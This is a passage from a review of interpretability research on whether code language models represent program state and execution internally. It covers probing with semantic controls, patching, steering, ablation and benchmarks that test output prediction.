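At regular points in training, Jin and Rinard saved the model's hidden states as it wrote programs, and averaged them over all layers to get a single list of 1,024 numbers for each command. They trained a linear probe and two MLPs, with one and two hidden layers, to predict the three features of the robot's state. Their score, which they call semantic content, is the geometric mean of the three accuracies:

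semantic content = (direction × position × obstacle)^(1/3)

The scores at the end of training were as follows, in per cent:

| Probe | Previous state | Current state | Next state | State after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 64.4 | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One-layer MLP | 83.6 | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two-layer MLP | 85.6 | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Baseline | – | 100 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

The "current" state results from the command the model is about to write, so even this column involves some prediction. The previous state, which depends only on commands already written, was easier to read with all three probes.

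These scores need to be compared with guessing. After one command, the linear probe predicted the robot's position correctly 85% of the time. But only one of the five commands moves the robot, so if all five are equally common, guessing "still at the start" is right at least 80% of the time. The direction scores are more informative because there are four possible directions. For states up to eight commands into a program, the linear probe was right 47% to 60% of the time, and the two-layer MLP 75% to 89%. Much of the information about direction is therefore not linearly recoverable, at least from the average over layers.

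The baseline for future states is given the true current state and assumes that it won't change. It did better than the probes in every case but one: two commands ahead, the two-layer MLP scored 77.3 and the baseline 75.6. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model encodes what it is going to write. The comparison favors the baseline in one way, because the probes don't get the true current state. But the model also has an advantage, because it has already processed the final grids, and near the end of a program a future state may be the final one.

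Another result supports their conclusion better. When Jin and Rinard made the model follow the randomly generated program for a task instead of its own, the scores fell, especially for current and future states. We would expect this if the model's hidden states reflect the commands it was going to generate.

They also found that the probes' scores rose together with the share of correct programs over the second half of training (R² between 0.82 and 0.90). This evidence is weaker than it seems, because each R² value is based on only about ten measurements and any two quantities that rise steadily during training will be correlated.

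The model could also have memorised states instead of working them out. Every training program had at least six commands, so the training data never included the result of a shorter program. The two-layer MLP still got the direction right 87% of the time after three commands, so memorised results can't explain all of this accuracy. However, the linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5% after five commands to 59.9% after six, the shortest length for which the model could have memorised results. Jin and Rinard take this as a sign that the model also recalls some states. Accuracy on position fell almost steadily as programs got longer, which fits a process that makes a small error at each step.

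### Does the model or the probe execute the program?

A more serious objection is that the probe itself may be running the program. Under this explanation, which Jin and Rinard call the syntactic record hypothesis, the hidden states contain only the starting grids and a list of commands such as `move`, `turnRight`, `move`, and the probe learns the rules of Karel from its training examples. A control task with random labels cannot rule this out, because random labels don't follow any rules that a probe could learn.

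Jin and Rinard's control keeps the commands but changes what they mean:

| Command in the program | Flipped meaning | Adversarial meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `move` | `move` | `turnLeft` |
| `turnRight` | `turnLeft` | `move` |
| `turnLeft` | `turnRight` | `turnRight` |
| `putMarker` | `putMarker` | `turnLeft` |
| `pickMarker` | `pickMarker` | `turnRight` |

In the earlier example, the robot ends up one square north and one east of its start, facing east. With the flipped meanings, it ends up one square north and one west, facing west. With the adversarial meanings, it turns left, moves one square west and turns left again, so it faces south.

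They ran all the model's programs again with each set of false meanings to get new labels. They then trained new probes to predict these labels from the same hidden states as before. If the hidden states contain only a list of commands, a probe should learn the false rules as easily as the true ones. If they contain the robot's true state, the false states should be harder to predict. For the current state, the scores were:

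| Probe | True meanings | Flipped | Drop | Adversarial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 53.1 | 10.1 |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1 | 76.7 | 2.3 | 66.7 | 12.4 |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3 | 80.6 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 6.2 |

(The drops come from unrounded scores.)

All the scores fell, and Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis on that basis. The result contradicts the claim that the hidden states contain *only* a record of the commands. But the states probably do contain such a record, because the probes still did well on the false meanings. For example, `putMarker` and `pickMarker` don't change any of the three features, but with the adversarial meanings they turn the robot in opposite directions. A probe that could read only the robot's true state couldn't tell them apart, yet the two-layer MLP reached 76.1.

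The small drops with the flipped meanings are harder to interpret. Without obstacles, swapping left and right mirrors the robot's path, so a probe could read the true state and reflect it. A small drop therefore fits both explanations. Jin and Rinard also repeated the test with the final grids blanked out, making the model follow the original programs. The one-layer MLP's drop then fell from 2.3 points to 0.1 with the flipped meanings, but hardly changed with the adversarial ones (12.2 points). The final grids may have caused most of the 2.3-point drop, because they show where the robot really ended up, which helps a probe only with the true meanings.

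The adversarial drop has a different problem, which is that the false states may simply be harder to predict. With the true meanings, two of the five commands don't change the robot's position or direction, but with the adversarial meanings all five can, so there is more to keep track of.

### A fairer version of the control

Jin and Rinard acknowledged both problems and designed a stricter test on the same kind of model. In *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024), they used random programs instead of the model's own, and replaced each final grid with a copy of the starting grid. For the false version of Karel, they changed only the meanings of `move`, `turnLeft` and `turnRight`, giving each the meaning of one of the others, so the false version is as difficult as the real one.

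They also worked out what a drop in accuracy proves. Let acc(*A*, *B*) be the accuracy when the model was trained on programs that follow the meanings *A* and the probe was trained and tested on the meanings *B*. With *M* for the true meanings and *M′* for the false ones, the contribution of the model's training is

acc(*M*, *M*) − acc(*M′*, *M*)

Measuring this directly would require training a second model on the false meanings. But if acc(*M′*, *M*) is no greater than acc(*M*, *M′*), which should hold when the two versions are equally difficult, then

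acc(*M*, *M*) − acc(*M′*, *M*) ≥ acc(*M*, *M*) − acc(*M*, *M′*)

The right-hand side gives a minimum for how much of the accuracy comes from what the model has learned, and it requires only a second probe.

For states after 6 to 10 commands, the one-layer MLP was about 48% accurate with a minimum of about 12 points, and the two-layer MLP was 51% accurate with a minimum of 15 points. For shorter and longer programs, whose results the model had never seen in training, accuracy was higher (52% and 58%) but the minimum was only 4 and 7 points. High accuracy can therefore accompany a small demonstrated contribution from the model. The minimum was also positive for the linear probe.

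Swapping just `move` and `turnLeft` gave nearly the same results. But when Jin and Rinard swapped only `turnLeft` and `turnRight`, the difference was around zero. They attribute this to the mirror images, and note that one positive result is enough because each result is only a minimum. This argument is reasonable, but it also means that the 2.3 points from the first experiment should count for very little, and the case for the model depends on the controls that change what `move` means.

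### What averaging over layers hides

Both experiments average the hidden states over all layers, so they can't show whether the model represents commands in early layers and the robot's state in later ones. The design doesn't require this averaging. Training the same probes separately on each layer, with the fairer control, would show in which layers the minimum contribution is largest.

The experiments also leave open whether the model uses the states that probes can read. Rinard says in MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* that "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question". In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) include use in their definition of a world model, requiring that the network's output be computable from its representation of the world.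 They also require checks that the representation isn't a trivial result of the data or the task. Jin and Rinard's controls address only the second requirement.

Even in small models, probes can read a state accurately when edits along the probes' directions fail to change the model's predictions to match. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained identical eight-layer networks on different worlds, including the board game Othello and several simplified versions of it. Probes could read the state of the world well in every model. They then edited hidden states in the directions the probes found, for example to change the colour of one piece, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. Each simplification of Othello's rules made such edits less effective. In a world of moving discs, edits to the discs' exact positions failed, although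 a different method of setting the hidden states worked.

Edits at different layers suggest that the Othello model assembles the board from the list of moves partway through the network, going from symbols to a state, at least for a game. The disc model instead seems to refine a picture of the next frame from layer to layer, so whether a model forms such a state may depend on what it has to predict.

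### Programs with variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did examine each layer of a small model trained on programs. Theirs has 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters. Each program consists of 16 assignments and a final question about one variable:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer in this shortened example is 8, which the model can find by following `z` to `q` to `b`. The real programs contain chains of up to four steps, as well as irrelevant chains.

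Training again went through three phases, with all six random starting points. The model first learned only that the answer is a number, and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to pick the number in the first or second line, which raised accuracy to 56%. Finally, it learned to follow chains, and accuracy exceeded 99.9%. The finished model still used the first-line shortcut when the answer was there. The second phase relied on position rather than syntax, which is another reason to interpret the labels in the Karel experiment cautiously.

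At the end of each line, linear probes read the values of all 26 possible variables correctly only 8.9% of the time, even at the best layer. A probe that succeeded only after the first line, when a single variable has a value, would score about 6%. So a model can answer almost perfectly without holding the full program state in a form that a linear probe can read at one token.

To find out where the information was instead, Wu and colleagues replaced hidden states in the original run with those from a copy of the program that had a different starting number. If the answer changed to the new number, that hidden state mattered. When the answer wasn't in the first line, the number passed from line to line along the chain between about layers 6 and 9 and reached the question around layer 10. Longer chains needed later layers. Depth in this model therefore corresponds to how many steps of the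 program it has followed, rather than to a move from syntax to semantics.

The model also represents names and values at the same layer. At the input to layer 6, Wu and colleagues found one small set of directions for variable names and another for numbers. Exchanging only the part of the hidden state along one set of directions had the intended effect in 87% of cases for names and 92% for numbers. The model needs the names to find the next link in the chain, which may explain why it keeps them while it works out the values.

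### Loops and branches

Wu and colleagues' programs have no loops or branches either, so the commands run in the order they are written and a model never has to compute which one comes next. In a loop, one token corresponds to several states, so researchers training a probe have to specify which pass's state it should predict.

Other recent studies of small models cover more of programming but don't test the same question. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, Webb and Ramapuram (2026) trained a model with 280 million parameters on programs in a language they designed, some of which call subroutines. They probed the model for the two numbers that a simple arithmetic program computes and compares. Probe accuracy dipped while the program was computing the second number, recovered once both were complete, and stayed fairly high after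 the comparison, when the program no longer stored either. But they probed only the final layer and had no control with alternative meanings, so the syntactic record hypothesis could still explain these results.

They did change the meanings of the symbols for GPT-5, a large model from 2025. Although the instructions explained the new meanings, the model's answers were no longer useful. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) also keeps programs the same and changes the rules a large model is given for them. These tests resemble Jin and Rinard's control, except that the model itself, rather than a probe, has to apply the new meanings.

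*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of programs. Its small model executes programs in a simplified language that can express any computation. After training on random programs, the model also ran programs written by people, including binary multiplication. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes a larger model, Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters and reliably predicts how Python programs run line by line. But both models were trained on the intermediate steps, which Jin and Rinard withheld from theirs. These results therefore show that a language model can learn to follow loops and branches when trained on each step, but not that it would learn to represent those steps from inputs and outputs alone.

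## Pretrained models working out what a program returns

The hypothesis is about models that, unlike Jin and Rinard's small one, learned from code on the internet. Researchers usually test such a model by giving it a short program and probing its hidden states for the result before it writes anything. They have found the result there, often after only a few layers. It is less clear whether the model can use the result at that depth, and whether the probe has found a computed value or just a number that was already in the program.

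### A readable answer and a usable one

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, generated 24,300 short Python programs in six families of equal size. In Value Tracking programs, a number passes unchanged through functions or containers. Computing programs do a few steps of arithmetic, Conditional programs choose a branch, and Function Call programs do calculations across nested functions. Loop programs repeat updates in a `for` loop, and Loop-unrolled programs write out the same updates line by line. Every answer is a single digit. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and studied the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in the most detail.

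One of their loop programs, in simplified form, is:

```
a, b = 3, 4
for i in range(4):
    a, b = b, a + 1

# The value of a is "
```

On each pass, `a` takes the old value of `b`, and `b` takes the old value of `a` plus 1. The pair goes from (3, 4) to (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so the answer is 5. The prompt ends just before the answer, so the hidden state of its last token can contain information from the whole program.

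Chen and colleagues took that hidden state after every layer. To test whether the answer could be read from it, which they call Availability, they trained a linear probe for each layer on other programs from the same family. The probe chooses among the ten digits and "not a single digit", so it doesn't have to name a digit when the hidden state contains little information.

To find out whether the answer was usable, which they call Readiness, they ran the model again on the last line alone, without the code. After a given layer, they replaced the last token's hidden state with the one from the full program and let the remaining layers finish. Those layers can't look back at the code, so a 5 has to come from the transplanted state. The bare line already makes some digits more likely than others, especially 1, so they corrected for this:

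corrected score = score with the transplanted state − score without it

The answer counts as usable at the first layer where 5 has the highest corrected score and the probe also predicts 5. Suppose the probe first predicts 5 from the output of layer 4, but the output of layer 15 is the first from which the remaining layers can produce 5. Chen and colleagues call the 11 layers in between "brewing".

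### How large the gap is

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, brewing lasted 10.7 layers on average, about 38% of the model's depth. The averages for the 16 models ranged from 24% to 42%. By family, across all the models, the results were as follows, in per cent of depth:

| Family | Readable from | Usable from | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Tracking | 10.0 | 52.2 | 43.0 |
| Computing | 19.0 | 45.0 | 30.1 |
| Conditional | 17.2 | 49.6 | 34.1 |
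| Function Call | 18.5 | 48.4 | 33.3 |
| Loop | 11.8 | 42.0 | 32.9 |
| Loop-unrolled | 15.8 | 43.4 | 31.2 |

(The gap is an average over programs that reached both points, so it isn't exactly the difference between the other two columns.)

Value Tracking has the longest gap, although its programs don't calculate anything. If brewing were the time a model needs to work out the result, Value Tracking should have had the shortest gap. Answers became usable at a similar depth in all six families, which suggests that the models prepare an answer for output around the middle layers, regardless of how hard it was to find.

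The early figures for readability also need some caution, because they record the first layer at which the probe is right, which can happen by luck. A probe with an independent 20% chance of being right at each of six layers would be right at least once 74% of the time. In the first 15% of the layers, the probes' average accuracy ranged from 20% to 72%, depending on the model and family. When Chen and colleagues counted only answers that stayed correct for two or three layers in a row, the gap remained around 10 layers. That makes luck a less likely explanation, although a lucky guess can easily repeat because hidden states in neighbouring layers are similar.

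The gap also can't be negative, because an answer counts as usable only if the probe can read it at the same layer. The probe was right no later than the transplanted run in 74.2% of programs, so the order usually holds.

### Four outcomes

Chen and colleagues then sorted the programs by what happened to the answer. A program is Resolved if the answer became usable and the model's final output was correct, and Overprocessed if the answer became usable but the output was wrong. If the answer never became usable, the program is Misresolved when the transplanted runs from the last quarter of the layers settled on one wrong digit, and Unresolved when they didn't settle on any. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the shares were, in per cent:

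| Family | Resolved | Overprocessed | Misresolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Tracking | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| Computing | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| Conditional | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Function Call | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
| Loop | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Loop-unrolled | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |

(These leave out the 0.1% to 5.9% of programs in each family whose answer the probe never read correctly.)

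As programs got harder, the two families failed in different ways. When Computing programs went from two steps of arithmetic to four, the Resolved share fell from 42.6% to 12.6% and the Overprocessed share rose from 25.4% to 47.5%. When Function Call programs went from one level of nesting to three, the Resolved share fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, and most of the failures were Unresolved. In both families, the depth in the model at which the probe could first read the answer hardly changed.

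The labels are not clear-cut. When the answer was labeled as never becoming usable, the model still wrote the correct digit 17.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits. In Value Tracking, it did so 41.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was relying on the code, which the transplanted runs had removed. That is plausible for most layers but can't explain the result at the last one, where the only remaining step is converting the hidden state into scores. Even there, the transplanted state gave the right digit for only 28.4% of these correct outputs.

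The correction is a more likely cause. Suppose the model gives 1 a score of 9 and 4 a score of 8, so it correctly writes 1. If the bare line alone gives them 5 and 2, subtracting those scores leaves 4 and 6, and the test records 4 as the model's answer. The same correction could make an answer look Overprocessed even though the model preferred 1 throughout. Chen and colleagues report that the readable-before-usable order holds without the correction but the shares of the four outcomes shift, so the order is the more reliable finding.

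### Why writing out a loop makes it harder

The example loop becomes four copies of `a, b = b, a + 1` when written out line by line. Fewer programs were Resolved in this form than as loops (28.0% against 35.5%), and more were Unresolved, even though a model no longer has to work out how often the line runs. The probe could read the answer at a similar depth in both versions, so the difference lies mainly in whether the answer became usable.

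Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in 107 matched pairs that update two variables, like the example. Besides attention, each layer of the model has an MLP, which processes each token separately. The two versions stayed close until layer 21, after which the MLPs raised the score of the correct digit more in the loop version.

They then copied MLP outputs from the loop version of each program into the written-out version, using 70 pairs in which the model had got the written-out version wrong. Copying from layers 25 and 26 closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct digit's score and fixed 13 of the 70 outputs. The control, which copied an MLP output from an unrelated program at layer 26 only, closed 29.5% of the gap and fixed none. Its fair comparison is copying from the loop version at layer 26 alone, which closed 59.8% of the gap and fixed one output. The late MLPs therefore seem to strengthen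 the right answer, but the evidence that this changes what the model writes depends on the two-layer test, which has no matching control.

### Checking the distinction

Three further experiments tested whether the point at which an answer becomes usable matters outside the original measurement. In the first, Chen and colleagues moved hidden states into a neutral prompt, `# The value of x is "`, and let the model choose from its whole vocabulary. States from before that point produced the correct answer 3% to 18% of the time, compared with 20% to 44% for states from that point. The result is reassuring, but the test is not very independent of the original because the two prompts are almost the same. They had also selected the layer because a nearly identical test first succeeded there, so we should expect some increase.

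For Overprocessed programs, mixing the earlier, usable state back in two layers later, at a weight of 30%, corrected 47.8% of the wrong outputs on average. With the same change, only 60% of the Computing programs that the model had originally answered correctly stayed correct.

For Unresolved programs, adding the first readable state near the end of the model corrected 22% to 38% of the outputs. Of the programs that the model had already answered correctly, 84% to 100% stayed correct. So the early states contain something that later layers can use, at least in some programs. Adding a state from a program with a different answer would show how many of the corrections come merely from disturbing a wrong output.

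Chen and colleagues also ran the models on 200 problems from CRUXEval-O, a benchmark in which a model predicts what a short Python function returns. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 50.5% right and Llama-2-7B got 17.5%, and the models ranked in broadly the same order as on the generated programs. The similar ranking supports the choice of programs but gives no evidence about brewing, because CRUXEval-O answers can be several tokens long and the researchers didn't measure the models' layers on this benchmark. Accuracy can also be misleading, as the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model scored 1% mostly because it copied the placeholder `??` from the prompt instead of giving an answer.

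### Numbers that are already in the prompt

If a program's answer is written in its code, a probe can read that answer from the model even if the model hasn't computed it. In a Function Call example from Chen and colleagues, the result is 3, which also appears in the condition `x > 3`. In a Conditional example, the function can return only 7 or 3, so guessing between them is right half the time.

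Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found that the interpretation of a result can depend on this possibility. They ran solutions to standard Python exercises, recorded the final value of a variable, and tested whether probes could read it from four code models. There were ten possible values, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. Probes on three of the models were right 2.8 to 3.7 times as often, which seems to show that these models represent the result of running the code.

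But each prompt contained only about three of the possible values, and picking one of those at random is right about 31% of the time. The probes' accuracy was only 0.9 to 1.2 times this baseline, and the margin of error included the baseline for all four models.

A short program shows why the stricter baseline is the right one:

```
x = 3
y = 8
z = 5
x = y
```

The final value of `x` is 8. Suppose the hidden state records only that 3, 5 and 8 appear in the program. A probe that picks one of them at random is right a third of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among ten values. It would do equally well if the last line were `x = z`, so its accuracy is not evidence that the hidden state represents what the program does. Beating 10% shows only that the hidden state contains information about the numbers in the prompt, and to beat 31% the probe also needs some information about which number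 belongs to `x`.

Even that isn't proof of execution, because a probe could favour the number written most recently. But the probes picked the actual value of `x` more often than the most recently written number (0.25 against 0.12). The study therefore leaves open whether these models represent the final value. Its main contribution is to show that comparing probes with the 10% baseline can't settle the question.

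In another experiment, the value was not written in the prompt, so the model had to follow a variable through the program. When a model answered incorrectly, probes recovered the correct answer at 5.8 to 9.3 times the present-value baseline in all six models. But the probes never did better than the models' own output scores, and the value they recovered was often the model's second choice.

When a probe finds the right answer but the model gives a wrong one, the model hasn't necessarily lost the answer on its way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha explain why with a small example. Suppose the answer is always 0 or 1, and the model always gives 0 a score of 0. It gives 1 a score of −1 when 1 is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model then answers 0 every time. A probe on its hidden states could find the correct answer every time the model is wrong, but so could anyone who looked at the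 score for 1. The information reaches the output scores but doesn't shift them enough to change the answer. This may be what happens with some Overprocessed programs.

The present-value baseline could also explain some of the brewing study's results. At their best layers, the probes for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were 72.2% accurate on Function Call and 95.7% on Value Tracking. Picking among several numbers in the code can't easily explain the Function Call result, but it could explain the Value Tracking result, since those programs may contain only one number that could be the answer. The early-layer results are more doubtful in every model family, because many of the accuracies are no higher than expected from picking a number in the code. Comparing them with a probe trained only on a list of each program's numbers would show at which layer the hidden states begin to add information. Without that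 comparison, "readable from 10% of depth" is weak evidence that a model has computed anything by then.

### Programs that an agent is still writing

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) applies the same approach to much larger programs. It studies coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit them and run tests over many steps. The researchers recorded 22,714 runs by two models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on two collections of real software problems. After each edit, they checked whether the code parsed or compiled, whether it passed all the tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether a test that used to pass had broken.

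They trained linear probes to predict these properties from hidden states and measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on SWE-Bench-Pro, the collection with several programming languages, the results were:

| Property | Layer 1 | Layer 11 | Layer 21 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
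| Parses or compiles | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Passes all tests | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Fewer failing tests | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Broke a passing test | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The three properties that depend on running the code were easiest to predict from the middle layers, while probe performance on compilation errors, the property closest to syntax, hardly varied with depth. This pattern seems to fit the hypothesis, although the result for compilation errors may have little to do with grammar. These errors are more common in some languages than in others, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising the language from its tokens, even in layer 1. The compilation-error probes did little better than chance on the other collection, which contains mostly Python that parses. Probes for passing all the tests transferred much better,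 with an AUC of up to 0.78.

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the state of the program several steps later. For Laguna-XS.2, the AUC for predicting whether the program would pass all tests started at about 0.77 on one collection and 0.82 on the other. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps ahead and then levelled off. They conclude that agents represent the outcome of edits they haven't made yet, and they call how far ahead these representations reach the "latent programming horizon".

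A simpler explanation is that the program often doesn't change in that time. Half of all runs had 52 steps or fewer, and the median number of edits was two. If an agent edits the code at steps 20 and 45, the program is the same at step 41 as at step 21, so a probe that reads the present state correctly at step 21 is also right about step 41. Some of the present-state results have a similar shortcut. The number of failing tests cannot have fallen before the first edit, so a probe does better just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything.

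Silva and colleagues trained control probes on shuffled labels, but this can't rule out either shortcut, because shuffling also destroys the patterns that the shortcuts rely on. A stronger test would use only cases where the outcome changes between the current step and the predicted one. The probe would also have to outperform a prediction based on task difficulty, since an agent is more likely to produce working code on an easy problem.

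### Models trained on execution traces

Most pretrained models have to infer what code does mainly from its text. Meta's Code World Model also learned from execution traces, which record each line as it runs and the values of the variables at that point. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* reports that these traces came from more than 120 million functions, and from software projects and programming contests. To predict what a program returns, the model writes out such a trace before giving the answer.

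This training helps a great deal with predicting results, but apparently not with every task. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur et al., 2026) cites an experiment on a smaller version with 8 billion parameters, where adding Python traces raised accuracy at predicting CRUXEval outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training, this version scored about the same on fixing real software problems with the traces (18.4%) as without them (18.6%).

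Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, examined where the full model still fails. The model got 85.0% of CRUXEval-O right and 91.4% of a similar test based on HumanEval. Some traces were too long to finish. Most of the other errors on CRUXEval-O involved strings, which made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the failures.

To separate the effect of data type from that of program structure, Rahmani tested the model on chains of simple functions. With numbers, lists and other non-string types, the model was right every time, even with five functions, though there were only ten examples of each type. With strings, accuracy fell from 75% for two functions to 25% for five. The model got 95.3% of individual string functions right, so if its errors were independent, it would have got chains of five right about 79% of the time.

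Rahmani's explanation is that the same characters can become different tokens in different places. The separator `-.` is a single token on its own, but that token doesn't appear when the model reads `a-.-.b`. A model asked to split the text at `-.` can't just look for a matching token, so tokenization limits how well it can simulate the program.

Models fail on long programs for another reason. Rahmani gave a model programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mainly because it wrote down a command that wasn't in the program and then continued from the wrong state. When Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, accuracy was still 90% after 128 steps. The model was much better at working out how a single line changes the variables than at keeping its place in the program.

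We learn little from this success about how values develop from layer to layer. The trace puts the full state into the text after every line, so execution advances across tokens and the model has to work out only one small change at a time. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* comes closer to testing internal computation, because its models can also jump to a chosen line without writing out the steps in between. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time, for jumps as well as for single steps. How much it computes internally depends on how many lines a typical jump skips. Comparing short and long jumps, and probing for the skipped values, would help to measure this.

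### Familiar patterns or execution?

In *Thinking Machines*, a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) argue that these models track program state surprisingly well without simulating execution. They argue that code is so regular that a model can reconstruct the likely state from patterns in its training data. They expect this to fail when a program departs from familiar templates.

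Several of the results fit that prediction. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did worse on programs that repeated a line four times instead of using a loop, which programmers rarely do. Its success rate on nested function calls fell almost to zero at three levels, although the calculations were trivial. In a task about moving objects between boxes, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probes could read the original contents of a box 54% to 87% of the time, but the current contents at most 29% of the time.

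The shuffled variables are harder to explain in this way, because a model is unlikely to have seen the same sequence of 128 shuffles before. Yet Code World Model updated the values correctly when it had the right commands. It may have learned the update rule from patterns in its training data, but it applied the rule to new values step by step, as an interpreter does. The disagreement is then mostly about how many steps a model can execute and how much of the work it has to write down, rather than whether it can execute code at all.

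Chen, Bucur and colleagues measured this with 400 test cases based on 371 real Python and C++ programs. They asked models for the final output with a short and a longer input, and for the values of several variables during and after a loop. None of the models could run code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with these results in per cent:

| | Short input, output | Longer input, output | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
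|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| Reasoning off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

Reasoning lets a model work through intermediate steps in text before it answers. When reasoning is off (for this model, the lowest setting), the model has to do nearly all the work in its hidden states, which is the case the brewing study examines. The large difference suggests that current models can do much more execution in writing than internally.

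The lower scores for values around the loop come from the same runs as the outputs for the longer input. A model that reached the output by following every step should usually be able to give these values too, so it may instead have used a shortcut, such as a formula for the total. But the questions about values were also harder in other ways, because they asked for several numbers in a fixed format. Chen, Bucur and colleagues caution against treating the difference as a measure of internal state tracking.

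Changing a language's rules so that familiar patterns give the wrong answer tests the sceptical view more directly. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gives models a formal definition of a language in which, for example, `+` means subtraction, then has them predict whether a program runs successfully or which rule it breaks.

The same idea could be combined with the brewing study's probes, which looked only for the final answer. In the written-out version of the example, an experimenter could probe for `a` and `b` at the end of each line. With ordinary addition, their values should be (4, 4), then (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6). If `+` meant subtraction, the same lines would give (4, 2), (2, 3), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The probes should find the second series in a model that follows the new rule internally, and the first in a model that relies on familiar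 patterns.

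## Interventions that test whether the model uses these representations

Even if probes found the right values of `a` and `b` after every line, the model's answer might not depend on those values. Researchers can test this by changing the model's internal activity while it runs and checking whether the effect on its output matches a prediction. Such interventions have changed which algorithm a model implements, which type it predicts and, less reliably, which language it writes. But the strongest form of the hypothesis also requires the model to work out what a program does from its representation of the program's structure, and there is almost no evidence for that.

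### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers ablate part of a model, such as a group of neurons, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the model then fails at a task, its performance depended on that part, which a probe can't show. But ablating almost any part can damage a network, so the result means little unless ablating the same number of random neurons does less damage.

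Patching copies internal activity from one run of the model into a second run. Wu and colleagues used it to trace values through their small model. If the second run then gives the first run's answer, the copied activity contains enough information to determine that answer.

Steering adds a direction to the hidden states. Researchers usually compute it from many pairs of inputs that differ in one property:

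*d* = average of (*h* with the property − *h* without it)

new *h* = *h* + *αd*

where *α* sets the strength. Averaging cancels much of what is particular to each pair, so if steering works on new programs, the model probably encodes the property in a similar way across programs.

Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, used all three methods to look for a small set of components that determines which programming language a model writes. They gave ten code models a short Python function followed by a tag indicating that more Python would follow, then tried to make the models predict keywords from Rust, C# or PHP instead. Patching succeeded in 2 of 45 cases. Steering made a keyword from the target language the most likely next token in 9 of 45, often only at strengths that also degraded the output. In one model, strong steering towards C# also added more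 than 120 pieces of C# syntax to the answers to unrelated prompts.

Failures like these are weak evidence that a model doesn't use a representation. The prompts still named Python, which may have outweighed the change. The results also depended on how many components the search kept. When Kumar and colleagues kept the 12 that had mattered most in ablation, the extracted sets outperformed random ones in 1 of 15 cases, compared with 6 of 15 when they kept 40. Patching can even have the opposite of the intended effect, as when copying C# activity into CodeLlama's Python prompt made the model more confident in Python. The researchers' explanation is that late-layer activity from the middle of a C# function doesn't fit a prompt that has just named Python, so the model falls back on its safest guess.

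Research on English has had similarly mixed results. Timkey (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, intervened on four attention heads that link verbs to their subjects. This affected the model's predictions more than intervening on random heads, but only by one of two measures.

### Neurons for one language and for all of them

Yin, Gu and Shen also ran ablations in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, the study that proposed concept layers. An existing method for finding neurons specific to one language had given unreliable results, so they developed their own. It scores each neuron by multiplying its activity by how strongly small changes in that activity affect the model's prediction error. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other.

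They silenced these neurons and had the models solve the HumanEval-X programming problems, with three attempts at each. The percentages solved by Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Neurons silenced | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| 4,656 Python neurons | 29.3 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 |
| 4,656 random neurons | 36.6 | 40.2 | 37.8 | 31.1 | 37.2 |
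| 315 Go neurons | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
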